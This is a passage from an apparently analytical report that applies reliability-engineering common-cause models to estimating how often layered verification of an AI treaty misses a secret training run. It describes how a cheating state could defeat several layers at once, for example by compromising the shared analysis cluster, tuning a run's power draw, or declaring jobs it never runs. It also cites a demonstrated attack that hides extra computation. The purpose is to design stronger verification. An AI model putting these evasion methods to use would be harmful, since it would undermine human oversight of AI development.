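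Another layer can still reduce risk beyond the takeover point, which Apostolakis treats as an upper limit on redundancy. In Epler's case, the second channel lies beyond the limit of 1.5, yet it reduces the chance of total failure from about 1.1% to 0.11%. In the treaty example, the third layer lies beyond the limit of 2.3 and still reduces the joint miss probability from 1.41% to 0.587%. Apostolakis calls anything beyond the limit "meaningless", which is too strong if it means that the next channel has no value. The takeover point shows when the independent calculation stops being a useful guide. The value of another layer depends on how much of the risk still comes from separate misses, and that share shrinks rapidly beyond that point.

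### Effective number of layers

The effective number of layers is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss probability. It expresses the damage from a common cause in a unit that is easier to grasp than a small probability. If *m* independent layers would give the same result, then *q*ᵐ = *Q*, and so:

*m* = ln *Q* / ln *q*.

In the worked case, the three layers detect violations about as well as 2.2 independent ones (ln 0.00587 / ln 0.10). Four layers are equivalent to 2.29 independent layers, and five to 2.30.

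The effective number then stops rising. Because *Q* cannot fall below β*q*, the effective number cannot exceed ln(β*q*) / ln *q*. The same expression gives the takeover point, where the floor overtakes the independent figure.

| Miss rate of each layer | β = 1% | β = 2% | β = 5% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

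These limits apply to any number of layers. They fit Jones's rule of thumb for engineering systems that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little when common causes are significant.

Effective numbers are only comparable between stacks whose layers have the same miss rate. The bottom row of the table has the lowest effective numbers, but each of its layers reduces the joint miss probability by a larger factor. With a β of 5%, the joint miss probability cannot fall below 0.05% for layers with a 1% miss rate, or below 0.5% for layers with a 10% miss rate.

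*Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on data-centre reliability, considers ten redundant components, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. With a common-cause fraction (β) of 1%, the chance is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. This is about 10¹⁶ times the independent figure, and about the same as the chance that two independent components both fail.

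The notes then repeat the calculation with components that are a tenth as likely to fail. The chance of total failure falls by a factor of ten billion, from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, if failures are independent, but only by a factor of ten, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, with the common cause included. The notes define β as a fraction of a component's separate failure probability, while Fleming's model defines it as a fraction of the total failure probability, but the difference is negligible at these values.

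### The largest fraction that a target allows

Negotiators may prefer to start from a target, such as 99.9% detection, and ask how small the common-cause fraction has to be. The floor has to lie at or below the permitted joint miss probability. If *D* is the target detection probability, then β*q* can be no more than 1 − *D*, and so:

β ≤ (1 − *D*) / *q*.

| Miss rate of each layer | Largest β for 99.9% detection | Largest β for 99.99% detection |
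|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% |

These limits are generous because they assume unlimited layers. In a real stack, all the layers can also miss for separate reasons, which lowers the β it can tolerate. At a 10% miss rate, three layers reach 99.9% detection only if β is zero, because three independent layers give exactly 99.9%. Four layers allow a β of about 0.90%, and five allow about 0.99%.

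At the same miss rate, three layers cannot reach 99.99% detection even if they are independent. Four layers reach it only if β is zero. Five layers reach it if β is at most about 0.09%, so fewer than one in 1,000 of each layer's misses can have a common cause.

The same calculation also gives the miss rate each layer needs to meet a detection target. If β is 5% and the treaty has three layers, 99.9% detection requires a miss rate of about 2% per layer, instead of the 10% that would be enough if the layers were independent. Littlewood cites a similar engineering example, in which a system needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 times. If the components were independent, each could fail 1.8% of the time. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each would need to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

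### Two meanings of "a 5% common cause"

Two people who both assume a 5% common cause for a treaty can calculate joint miss probabilities that differ by a factor of ten if they take 5% of different quantities.

In the beta-factor model, the percentage refers to a layer's misses. Rausand describes β as the fraction of an item's failures that have a common cause. If each layer misses 10% of violations and 5% of those misses have a common cause, the common cause is present in 0.5% of violations, which caps the detection probability at 99.5%.

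Someone assessing a treaty might instead mean that 5% of all violations would defeat every layer. An intelligence analyst makes this kind of estimate when they see a 5% chance that the other state has found a way around the whole system. The 5% is then *c* itself, so multiplying it by *q* would be a mistake, and detection probability cannot exceed 95%.

| | 5% of each layer's misses | 5% of all violations |
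|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common cause (*c*) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Common-cause fraction (β) when *q* = 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Joint miss probability, 3 layers | 0.587% | 5.014% |
| Joint miss probability, 5 layers | 0.501% | 5.000% |
| Cap on detection | 99.5% | 95% |

An example in Littlewood's paper shows how serious the confusion can be. Two similar pumps provide emergency cooling, and either is enough. Both are certain to fail in 10% of operating environments, and both work in the rest. The pair therefore has the same 10% chance of failing as a single pump, so the second pump brings no benefit. An analyst who took the 10% of environments as β, and combined it with the 10% failure probability of a single pump, would calculate a risk of only 1.8% for the pair.

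If an estimate refers to all violations, the analyst can enter it directly into the same formula as *c*, or divide it by the miss rate to get β, since β = *c* / *q*. The analyst can also check the estimate against the miss rates. Because the common cause makes every layer miss, *c* cannot be larger than any layer's overall miss rate. For example, if 5% of violations defeat all the layers, each layer must miss at least 5% of violations, so an estimate that each misses only 1% must be inconsistent with that figure.

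When such a contradiction appears, the quoted miss rate probably leaves the common cause out. A trial of a power detector, for example, would normally assume that the readings are genuine. Suppose each layer misses 10% of violations when the common cause is absent, and the common cause defeats all of them in another 5% of cases. A single layer's overall miss rate is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5%.

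For three layers, the joint miss probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. This is close to the 5.014% in the table because separate misses add little when the common cause is this likely. The detection probability is still capped at 95%.

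## Adjust for unequal layers and for causes that reach only some of them

The floor of β times *q* assumes that every layer has the same miss rate. Real layers will differ. The earlier estimates included 13% for power monitoring and as much as 60% for one round of inspections. The floor therefore depends on which layer's miss rate is used for *q*.

Take three layers with unequal miss rates: 5% for chip attestation, 13% for power monitoring and 30% for inspections. Only the 13% has a source. The other miss rates in this section are illustrative assumptions, as are the values of β unless a source is named. If the three layers fail independently, the joint miss probability is:

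0.05 × 0.13 × 0.30 = 0.00195, or about 0.2%.

### The best layer sets an upper limit

One limit holds however the layers' failures are related. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, write the chance that two items both fail as the chance that one fails, multiplied by the chance that the other fails given that the first has:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A).

The second factor is at most 1, so the chance that both layers fail is at most Pr(A). By the same reasoning, it is at most Pr(B). For any number of layers, the joint miss probability is likewise at most the smallest miss rate among them.

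Of 1,000 hypothetical secret runs, attestation misses 50, power monitoring misses 130 and inspections miss 300. In the worst case, the other two layers also miss all 50 runs that attestation misses, so the joint miss probability is 5%. If the layers were independent, only about two runs would escape all three.

Even an analyst who doesn't know the value of β can therefore promise 95% detection, provided that attestation's 5% miss rate is correct and includes misses from shared causes.

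The joint miss probability could also be below the 0.2% that independence gives, because failures can be negatively related, so that one makes another less likely. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two machines that expose each other to heat or vibration. When one breaks down, the other runs in better conditions. A treaty might benefit from a similar effect if tampering with chips required more engineers, any of whom could talk. Nobody should count on this without evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the independent figure as the best possible case.

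The upper limit also leads to a check on any formula. Adding a layer, even a poor one, cannot raise the joint miss probability if the existing layers stay the same, because the runs that escape five layers, for example, are a subset of those that escape the first three.

### Two ways to choose *q*

The range from 0.2% to 5% is wide, and narrowing it requires an estimate of the common cause. With unequal layers, the formula keeps its shape but gives each layer its own separate miss probability:

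*Q* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃, where *r*ᵢ = (*q*ᵢ − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

As before, *c* is the probability that the common cause is present. The difficulty is how to get *c* from β.

One convention multiplies β by the smallest miss rate. With a β of 5%, *c* is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The separate miss probabilities are then about 4.8%, 12.8% and 29.8%, and the joint miss probability is:

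0.0025 + 0.9975 × 0.048 × 0.128 × 0.298 ≈ 0.0043, or 0.43%.

Another convention multiplies β by the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for three layers is the cube root of their product. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it for non-identical redundant channels, such as different types of gas detector monitoring the same area. Here the geometric mean is 12.5%, so *c* is about 0.62% and the joint miss probability is about 0.79%.

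The second result is nearly twice the first, although both use a β of 5%. A cause that defeats every layer accounts for the same number of misses in each, and that number is a larger share of a good layer's misses than of a poor one's:

| Layer | Miss rate | Shared misses, using the smallest miss rate | Shared misses, using the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |
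| Power monitoring | 13% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Inspections | 30% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

No single β can describe unequal layers. The smallest-rate convention applies the 5% to the best layer, while the geometric mean applies it to a hypothetical layer of intermediate quality. Using the smallest rate always gives the lower floor, so a cautious analyst might prefer the geometric mean, although the geometric mean can produce impossible results.

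Suppose the three miss rates were 0.1%, 50% and 50%. Their geometric mean would be 6.3%, and a β of 5% would put *c* at about 0.32%. The common cause would then defeat the best layer more than three times as often as that layer fails for any reason, which is impossible. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the geometric mean may be unrealistic unless the failure rates are of the same order of magnitude.

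### When two more layers appear to do harm

Adding two weak layers, a whistleblower programme that misses the run 50% of the time and national intelligence that misses it 40% of the time, should help a little. If all five layers were independent, the joint miss probability would fall from 0.195% to 0.039%.

| | Smallest miss rate | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, 3 layers | 0.25% | 0.62% |
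| Joint miss probability, 3 layers | 0.43% | 0.79% |
| Common cause, 5 layers | 0.25% | 1.04% |
| Joint miss probability, 5 layers | 0.29% | 1.07% |

Under the geometric-mean convention, adding the two new layers raises the calculated joint miss probability from 0.79% to 1.07%, an increase that the subset argument rules out.

The arithmetic is correct, but the convention has raised the probability of the common cause even though nothing in the world has made it more likely. The new layers miss more often than the old ones, so they pull the geometric mean up from 12.5% to 20.8%, and multiplying by the same β then raises *c* from 0.62% to 1.04%. Any trick that defeats all five layers must also defeat the original three, so if a state had a 0.62% chance of defeating those three with one trick, its chance of defeating all five with it cannot be higher.

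The smallest-rate convention avoids this problem, since adding a poor layer doesn't change the smallest miss rate. But it can understate the joint miss probability when the new layer is very good. Suppose the verifier starts with the original three layers and adds one that misses only 1% of runs. The smallest miss rate drops from 5% to 1%, so *c* drops from 0.25% to 0.05%, and the joint miss probability falls from 0.43% to about 0.05%. If the common cause defeats the new layer too, *c* should have stayed at 0.25%, and the joint miss probability would be 0.25%, almost five times as high.

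It is better to use a convention at most once, to get a starting value of *c* for a particular set of layers. After that, *c* is the probability of a particular event, and it should change only for a reason. If the common cause can also defeat the new layers, *c* stays the same. If the new layers sometimes withstand it, the probability that a common cause defeats every layer falls. With *c* held at 0.62%, adding the whistleblower programme and intelligence lowers the joint miss probability from 0.79% to 0.66%. Anyone who publishes such a figure should also give *c*, so that readers don't have to guess which miss rate β was applied to.

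### Does a shared cause really defeat every layer?

Critics can fairly call the beta-factor model too pessimistic, because a shared cause rarely disables everything it reaches. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) found 20 versions of the model, and many of the later ones are meant to correct this pessimism.

Partial failures also occur outside nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Among 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is, they counted 54 dangerous failures that had gone undetected until a test or a real demand. Thirteen of the 54 came from three common-cause events. One event disabled nine transmitters, and the other two disabled two each.

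The PDS method, a Norwegian way to calculate the reliability of safety systems, allows for partial failures by multiplying β by a correction factor. Rausand and Lundteigen list the factor's values for systems that, like the treaty, need only one working channel. The factor is 1 for two channels, 0.5 for three, 0.3 for four, 0.2 for five and 0.15 for six.

The 0.5 comes from a judgement that a shared cause that has disabled two channels has a 50% chance of disabling the third. The later values imply that this chance rises to 60% (0.3 / 0.5) for a fourth channel and about 67% for a fifth. These are expert estimates, not measurements. Govardhan Rao and colleagues class the PDS method among those based on IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, but the standard's own table is the source to use when citing its factors.

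The table below shows how the correction changes the floor when every layer has a miss rate of 10%. The last column uses the β of 15% that Hauge and colleagues suggest for process transmitters.

| Layers | Correction factor | Floor, β = 5%, uncorrected | Floor, β = 5%, corrected | Floor, β = 15%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
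| 5 | 0.2 | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The objection is therefore a strong one, since the correction halves the floor for three layers and cuts it by 80% for five. The floor also now falls as layers are added, because each new layer has some chance of withstanding the common cause. But it falls slowly. Going from three layers to five lowers the corrected floor by 60%, whereas it would lower the independent joint miss probability by 99%. With five layers, the corrected floor of 0.10% is still 100 times the independent figure.

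The corrected floor also omits cases in which a shared cause defeats two layers and the third misses the run for a separate reason. For three layers with a β of 5%, adding the floor to the independent product gives a joint miss probability of 0.35%. Including the mixed cases raises it to about 0.40%, assuming the different causes are independent of one another.

#### Which β the factors apply to

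The correction is easy to misuse because the PDS method defines β differently. According to Hauge and colleagues, β in this method is the chance that a particular second component fails from a shared cause, given that one has failed. This matches the usual definition for two components. For three or more, β also includes causes that defeat only some of them, which the correction factor then removes.

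In the beta-factor model as used for the treaty, β already covers only causes that defeat every layer. An analyst who asked experts for that share and then multiplied it by 0.5 would correct twice for causes that reach only some layers. The factors should be applied only to a β estimated for pairs of layers.

Even with good records, the estimate of β depends noticeably on how β is defined. From the same 54 transmitter failures, Hauge and colleagues calculated a β of 24% by counting every component that failed in a common-cause event, 13% by counting each event as a double failure, and 18% by the PDS method. The PDS figure relies on the assumption that the transmitters came in groups of nine, because the records did not show which ones backed each other up.

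Overall, they suggested values of 11–20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5–7% in an earlier PDS handbook. Equipment on an oil platform is a poor guide to a treaty, and the reviewers sometimes counted failures in unrelated safety systems as a common-cause event. Still, the last column of the table shows that a more realistic β can undo a correction for partial failures. With three layers, the floor is higher than it was without either change.

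#### Rare total failures can still dominate

Rausand and Lundteigen also work through a model in which shocks rarely disable every channel. Shocks strike a three-channel system at random, and each channel independently has a 20% chance of failing in a shock. All three fail in only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of shocks. With the failure rates in their example, shocks that disable all three account for about 1% of one channel's failures.

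Shared causes that disable every layer contribute about 3.5 in 10,000 to the chance that the whole system is down when it is needed, compared with 0.21 in 10,000 from separate failures. Showing that most shared causes disable only some layers therefore doesn't justify ignoring those that disable all of them.

This model has no fixed floor, because a fourth channel would cut the shocks' contribution by another factor of five. But this assumes that the channels respond independently to a shock, which is the original independence assumption applied within each shock.

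A 50% chance that a cause defeating two layers also defeats the third could be too low for a treaty, because the PDS factors describe accidents rather than deliberate evasion. If a state planning a secret run finds that its method would defeat attestation and power monitoring but not inspections, it can keep working on the plan or abandon it. The violations that go ahead are therefore likely to be those for which the state thinks it can defeat every layer.

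### Working with groups of layers

A single correction factor treats all combinations of layers as equally likely to fail together, which is implausible for a treaty. A flaw that defeats attestation may well affect power monitoring, but it probably won't stop an employee from talking. When the analyst can say which layers a cause would reach, it is better to include this in the calculation.

Reliability engineers do this by grouping components that share a vulnerability. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, let one component belong to several groups. In their cooling-system example, the first of three pumps shares a maintenance team and a location with the second, and an installation procedure with the third. The model gives each pair its own shared failure event. The event shared with the second pump accounts for 3.9% of a pump's failures,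 and the event shared with the third accounts for only 0.1%. A single β for all three pumps would hide this difference.

For the treaty, suppose that five layers each have a miss rate of 10%. Three are technical: attestation, power monitoring and inspections that rely on instruments. The other two, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, depend on human sources. Assume three causes:

- One defeats all the technical layers and accounts for 10% of each one's misses, so its probability is 1%.
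- One defeats both human-source layers and accounts for 20% of each one's misses, so its probability is 2%.
- A rarer one defeats all five layers and accounts for 1% of each one's misses, so its probability is 0.1%.

If the causes occur independently, the calculation can take one group at a time. With the cause that defeats every layer set aside, each technical layer needs a separate miss probability of 9.0%, and each human-source layer 8.1%, to keep its overall miss rate at 10%.

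- All three technical layers miss: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.090³ ≈ 0.0107.
- Both human-source layers miss: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.081² ≈ 0.0264.
- Both groups miss: 0.0107 × 0.0264 ≈ 0.00028.
- Joint miss probability, with the cause that defeats everything: 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00028 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

If a single cause accounting for 10% of each layer's misses had reached all five, the joint miss probability would have been 1.0%, nearly eight times as high. The grouped stack is equivalent to 2.9 independent layers, compared with 2.0 for the single-cause stack. It does better even though its shared fraction is just as large for the technical layers and larger for the human-source layers, because two separate things have to go wrong for all five layers to miss.

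Most of the remaining risk comes from the cause that looked least important. The rare cause that reaches all five layers contributes 0.10 of the 0.13 percentage points. The result is therefore very sensitive to a number that is particularly hard to estimate:

| Share of each layer's misses from a cause that defeats all five | Joint miss probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.13% |
| 2% | 0.23% |
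| 5% | 0.53% |

An analyst who leaves out this cause because nobody can think of an example would claim a joint miss probability of 0.03%, less than a quarter of the figure with a share of 1%. O'Connor and Mosleh's cooling system has a similar weak point. Any one of its three pumps is enough, but all three depend on two generators. A shared generator failure, with a probability of 0.012%, makes up 72% of the system's total failure probability.

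#### Giving known causes their own entry

Sometimes the shared cause is a specific piece of equipment. Hauge and colleagues describe a shutdown during a fire in which several emergency valves closed too slowly. Investigators found that the same hydraulic unit powered them all. Workers had recently overhauled the unit and had probably left air in the lines. The event had first looked like a typical common-cause failure of the valves, but Hauge and colleagues say the calculation should ideally list the unit as a separate source of failure.

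Rausand's slides call this explicit modelling and recommend it for causes such as shared equipment, power failures and human error. A fraction such as β then covers only causes that are unidentified or too numerous to list. In a treaty calculation, each known cause would have a probability and a list of the layers it defeats. If analysts take a cause out of β and model it explicitly, they should reduce β accordingly so that they don't count the cause twice.

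This approach also removes the need to choose a miss rate to multiply by β, because each cause has its own probability. Return to the five unequal layers, with miss rates of 5%, 13%, 30%, 50% and 40%, and keep the probabilities of the three causes at 1%, 2% and 0.1%. The technical layers all miss about 1.1% of the time when the cause that defeats everything is absent, and the human-source layers both miss about 21% of the time. The joint miss probability is:

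0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0114 × 0.206 ≈ 0.0033, or 0.33%.

The rare cause that defeats every layer now accounts for less than a third of the joint miss probability. About 60% comes from cases in which one cause defeats the technical layers and the human sources also fail to notice the run, usually for separate reasons. Without the whistleblower programme and national intelligence, the joint miss probability would be 1.24%. Adding these two weak layers, which seemed to do harm under the geometric-mean convention, cuts it by almost three-quarters because the cause that defeats the technical layers does not reach them.

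## Choose a common-cause fraction without failure data

No AI treaty has ever operated, so nobody can count how many of a layer's misses had a common cause. An analyst still has to choose a value for β, because the floor is proportional to it. Engineers' estimates of β, drawn from decades of equipment records, are a reasonable starting point. But they are a weak guide to deliberate cheating, so the analyst also has to consider what the layers share and how hard a violator would look for a way to exploit it.

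As before, probabilities without a named source are illustrative assumptions.

### Values from nuclear plants and oil platforms

Some of the best records of common-cause failures come from U.S. nuclear plants. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) used 268 common-cause events and about 7,500 independent failures from 1997 to 2015. In 56 of the 268 events, the common cause disabled every component in the group.

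Their results need converting before anyone can use them as β, because they describe failure events and β describes the failures of a single component. In groups of three, 98.1% of failure events involve one component, 1.44% involve two and 0.47% involve all three. A thousand events therefore produce this many component failures:

981 + 2 × 14.4 + 3 × 4.7 ≈ 1,024.

About 14 of these come from events that disable all three components, so the equivalent β is 14 / 1,024, or 1.4%. The same conversion gives 4.0% for pairs, 1.0% for groups of four and 0.2% for groups of five. However, the plants had only seven common-cause events in groups of five, and none disabled the whole group. The result for groups of six is higher than for groups of five, at 0.3%, which suggests that neither of these two figures is reliable.

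The nuclear estimates have also changed over time. The estimated share of events that disable all three components was 2.6% in data from 1980–1995, more than five times the latest figure. Plants had many more common-cause events in the early 1980s, and later analyses left those years out. Some of the fall may come from a change in method, since analysts decided that their earlier assumption for applying data from small groups to larger ones was very conservative.

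Values from oil and gas are higher. Hauge and colleagues (2015) suggest values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. Across all the equipment they reviewed, 211 of 795 dangerous undetected failures, or 27%, belonged to common-cause events. Some installations had no such events for certain types of equipment, while others had a great many. Before this study, the industry's values came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), a later edition of the Norwegian reliability handbook, gives updated common-cause values.

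The oil and gas values apply to pairs, and the PDS correction factor of 0.5 converts them to groups of three:

| Source of the estimate | β for two components | β for three components |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. nuclear plants, 1997–2015 (Ma and colleagues) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| PDS handbook, 2013 | 5–7% | 2.5–3.5% |
| Six Norwegian oil and gas installations (Hauge and colleagues) | 11–20% | 5.5–10% |

Jones's rule of thumb for engineering systems in general is that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. For three layers with a 10% miss rate, the last column of the table implies a floor between 0.14% and 1.0%. The β of 5% in the earlier examples gives a floor of 0.5%, which is inside that range.

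### Why equipment records are a weak guide

Engineers distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause but does no harm without it. In an example from Hauge and colleagues, the root cause is a calibration error, and the coupling factor is that the same operator calibrates every transmitter on a vessel.

Root causes on an oil platform are things like wear, bad weather and honest mistakes, but a state cheating on a treaty can create one deliberately. If it learns that one contractor calibrates every sensor, it can bribe the contractor. Equipment records show how often a coupling factor leads to accidental failures, which may have little to do with how often an opponent would exploit it.

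The records also depend on someone finding the failures. Operators typically test the equipment in the Norwegian study once a year, so they eventually find a valve that will not close. No routine test would expose a secret training run that every layer had missed. A treaty's records might include runs that some layers missed and others detected, but not runs that every layer missed. An estimate of β from those records would be too low, and could be zero even if all the layers had repeatedly failed together.

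Most engineering values describe groups of similar components, such as three pumps of the same design. A power meter and an informant have very little in common, so accidents that defeat both should be rarer than accidents that stop two pumps.

Industries that lack failure records often use checklists instead. Nine of the 20 versions of the beta-factor model in the review by Govardhan Rao and colleagues work this way. Experts score a system's defences, such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training, and the scores determine β. A treaty designer could borrow many of the questions, but the scores were made for equipment, and none of the 39 factors that the review lists for such models concerns a person trying to defeat the system.

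### What the AI layers share

A more direct approach is to list what the layers have in common. Dung and Mai (2026) did something similar, also without failure records, for alignment techniques (methods of making AI systems behave safely). In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they named seven conditions that might make a technique fail, checked seven techniques against them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions.

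A list for the treaty might look like this:

| Shared component or assumption | Layers that depend on it | How they could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted analysis cluster | Network taps and analogue sensors | A compromised cluster reports that the readings match the declaration |
| Declared work really ran | Power monitoring and other checks against the declaration | The state declares a job, skips it and uses the chips for the secret run |
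| The chips' actual power draw | On-chip power readings and external meters | The state adjusts the secret run until its power draw looks normal |
| Host state's permission | Inspections and staff interviews | The state delays a visit or decides who is available to talk |
| Number and loyalty of the staff involved | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence | The state confines the run to a few loyal people |

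The trusted cluster is the clearest example. Baker and colleagues count network taps and analogue sensors as separate layers. The devices differ, but both produce sensitive data that neither side wants to hand over, so both layers need a computer that both sides trust to analyse the data confidentially. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an unsolved problem. If the two layers used the same cluster, a state that compromised it could defeat both without tampering with the taps or sensors. Chip attestation could have the same weakness, because the chips' logs also need confidential analysis.

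A verifier that does not trust a chip's own power readings might install an external meter. The meter protects against a state that falsifies the chip's readings, but not against one that changes the power draw itself, because both instruments measure the same physical quantity and would correctly report the same misleading number.

Inspections and interviews share a political dependence on the host state. Inspectors need visas, an escort and building access, and interviewers need staff whom the government allows to speak. A host state in a dispute with the verifier could stop both on the same day. A refusal might count as evidence of a violation, so a plausible delay that lasts until training ends is more dangerous.

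No row in the table reaches every layer, which suggests that β is lower for the whole stack than for some of the groups within it. The grouped calculation can handle this difference. However, a state could combine several rows in a single plan, such as a compromised cluster, a delayed inspection and a small loyal staff, and the plan itself would then be the common cause from the verifier's point of view.

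### A power limit that depends on other layers

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows how much one layer can depend on the rest. In it, Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much secret computation a chip could do without using more energy than its declared work might require.

The energy an operation uses varies. In tests on an Nvidia A100 chip, the most energy-intensive kind of operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because some data values take more energy to process than others.

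A cheating operator can exploit this range by running the declared job on data that takes little energy. The verifier has to allow for the expensive case, so the operator can spend the difference on secret work. Suppose the declared job fills 42% of the chip's capacity, and each secret operation costs 0.51 picojoules. As a multiple of the chip's capacity, the energy saved on the declared job pays for this much secret work:

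0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 0.90.

Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The operator also needs time to run the secret work. The declared job leaves 58% of the period free, and the chip works twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so there is enough time for 1.16 as well. In the worst case, the energy reading therefore cannot rule out secret work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the whole period at the declared format.

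The paper uses the symbol β for the ratio of hidden computation to a chip's capacity. That ratio is unrelated to the common-cause fraction, also written β, which is the fraction of a layer's misses that are shared.

The 1.16 is an upper bound that assumes the operator can achieve every advantage at once. The researchers also built a working attack, in which a cheating run used the same energy as an honest one while doing extra work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The results may not carry over to other chips or to a whole data centre. The energy readings also came from the chip's own counter instead of the external meter that a verifier would use.

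The verifier can lower the bound, but mostly by relying on something other than the meter:

| What the verifier can also check or assume | Hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Secret work resembles the AI workloads that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
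| The chip is never cold and idle | 5.9% |

Each row keeps the conditions in the rows above it. Re-running the declared work requires a trusted cluster, as do network taps. It helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the monitored chip ran at; otherwise the bound stays at about 100%. The researchers describe three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready to use. The chip could report it in a form the verifier can authenticate, the facility could lock it by policy, or an antenna could pick it up from outside. If the verifier relied on the chip's own report, a flaw in chip attestation would also weaken power monitoring.

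Every row also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. If the state declared a large job and never ran it, the secret run could use that job's whole energy allowance. Another layer has to check that the job ran, so an analyst who treats power monitoring as independent of that layer is counting the same evidence twice.

### Separate bad luck from deception

A list of shared components shows where to look for common causes but does not give a value for the common-cause fraction. One way to narrow the range is to divide each layer's misses, as in the inspection example, into those where the verifier did not look in the right place and those where it looked but the state deceived it.

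A network tap, for example, may miss the secret run because the sample of data it copies leaves the run out. If each layer draws its own random sample, these misses are independent, and only deception can make layers fail together. But the state must not know the samples in advance. If all the layers followed one schedule and the state obtained it, the misses would no longer be random.

Let *s* be the chance that a layer does not look in the right place, and *d* the chance that the state can deceive it when it does. The layer's miss rate is:

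*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*.

A trick that deceives every layer must deceive this one, so the probability of the common cause cannot be higher than *d*. Dividing by the miss rate gives a ceiling on β:

β ≤ *d* / *q*.

Suppose a layer misses 10% of violations and has a 5% chance of not looking in the right place. Then *d* is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%, and β can be at most 53%. That ceiling is high, but experts then only have to judge how likely it is that a trick that deceived this layer would also deceive all the others. If they judge the chance to be one in ten, the common cause has a probability of 0.53%, and β is 5.3%.

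The split also shows why β should rise when the verifier inspects more often. In the earlier inspection example, one round of visits had a miss rate of 16%, and a single trick had a 10% chance of fooling the inspectors everywhere, so the ceiling on β was 62%. A second random round cuts the miss rate to 10.4%, but the trick's chance of working stays at 10%, so the ceiling rises to 96%. The extra visits reduce separate misses, which are not part of the floor. An analyst who kept the same β after doubling the inspections would wrongly calculate a lower floor.

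### Average over the values that β might take

β will still be uncertain after this work. Using its most likely value and mentioning the uncertainty only in a footnote can badly understate the floor.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that β is 1% and a 10% chance that the layers share a serious weakness that makes it 50%. The average is:

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% = 5.9%.

The floor is β times *q*, so if *q* is known, the expected floor depends only on the average of β. For layers with a 10% miss rate, it is 0.59%, compared with 0.10% at the most likely value. The expected cap on detection is 99.4%, not 99.9%. (The 5.9% has no connection with the same figure in the power study.)

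The full formula for the joint miss probability is slightly nonlinear in β because β also affects the separate misses. For three layers, putting the average β of 5.9% into the formula gives 0.674%, while averaging the results for the two values of β gives 0.679%.

About 85% of the average comes from the unlikely case, so that is where the analyst should put most effort:

| Chance that β is 50% rather than 1% | Average β | Expected floor when *q* = 10% |
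|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.59% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 1.08% |

Doubling the chance of the serious weakness from 10% to 20% raises the average from 5.9% to 10.8%. Doubling the lower value of β from 1% to 2% raises it only to 6.8%, so experts could debate that value at length without changing the average much.

Estimates from real equipment can be skewed in the same way. Ma and colleagues reproduce an earlier probability distribution, based on nuclear data from 1995–2005, for the share of failure events in a pair of components that disable both. Its mean is 1.75%, but its median works out to about 0.8%.

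The average of β is enough only if *q* does not change with it. A serious shared weakness would probably make each layer worse too. If the miss rate is 10% when β is 1% but 20% when β is 50%, the expected floor is:

0.90 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.0109, or 1.09%.

Multiplying the average β of 5.9% by the average miss rate of 11% would give a floor of only 0.65%. When β and the miss rate are likely to rise together, the analyst should calculate the floor for each case and then average the floors.

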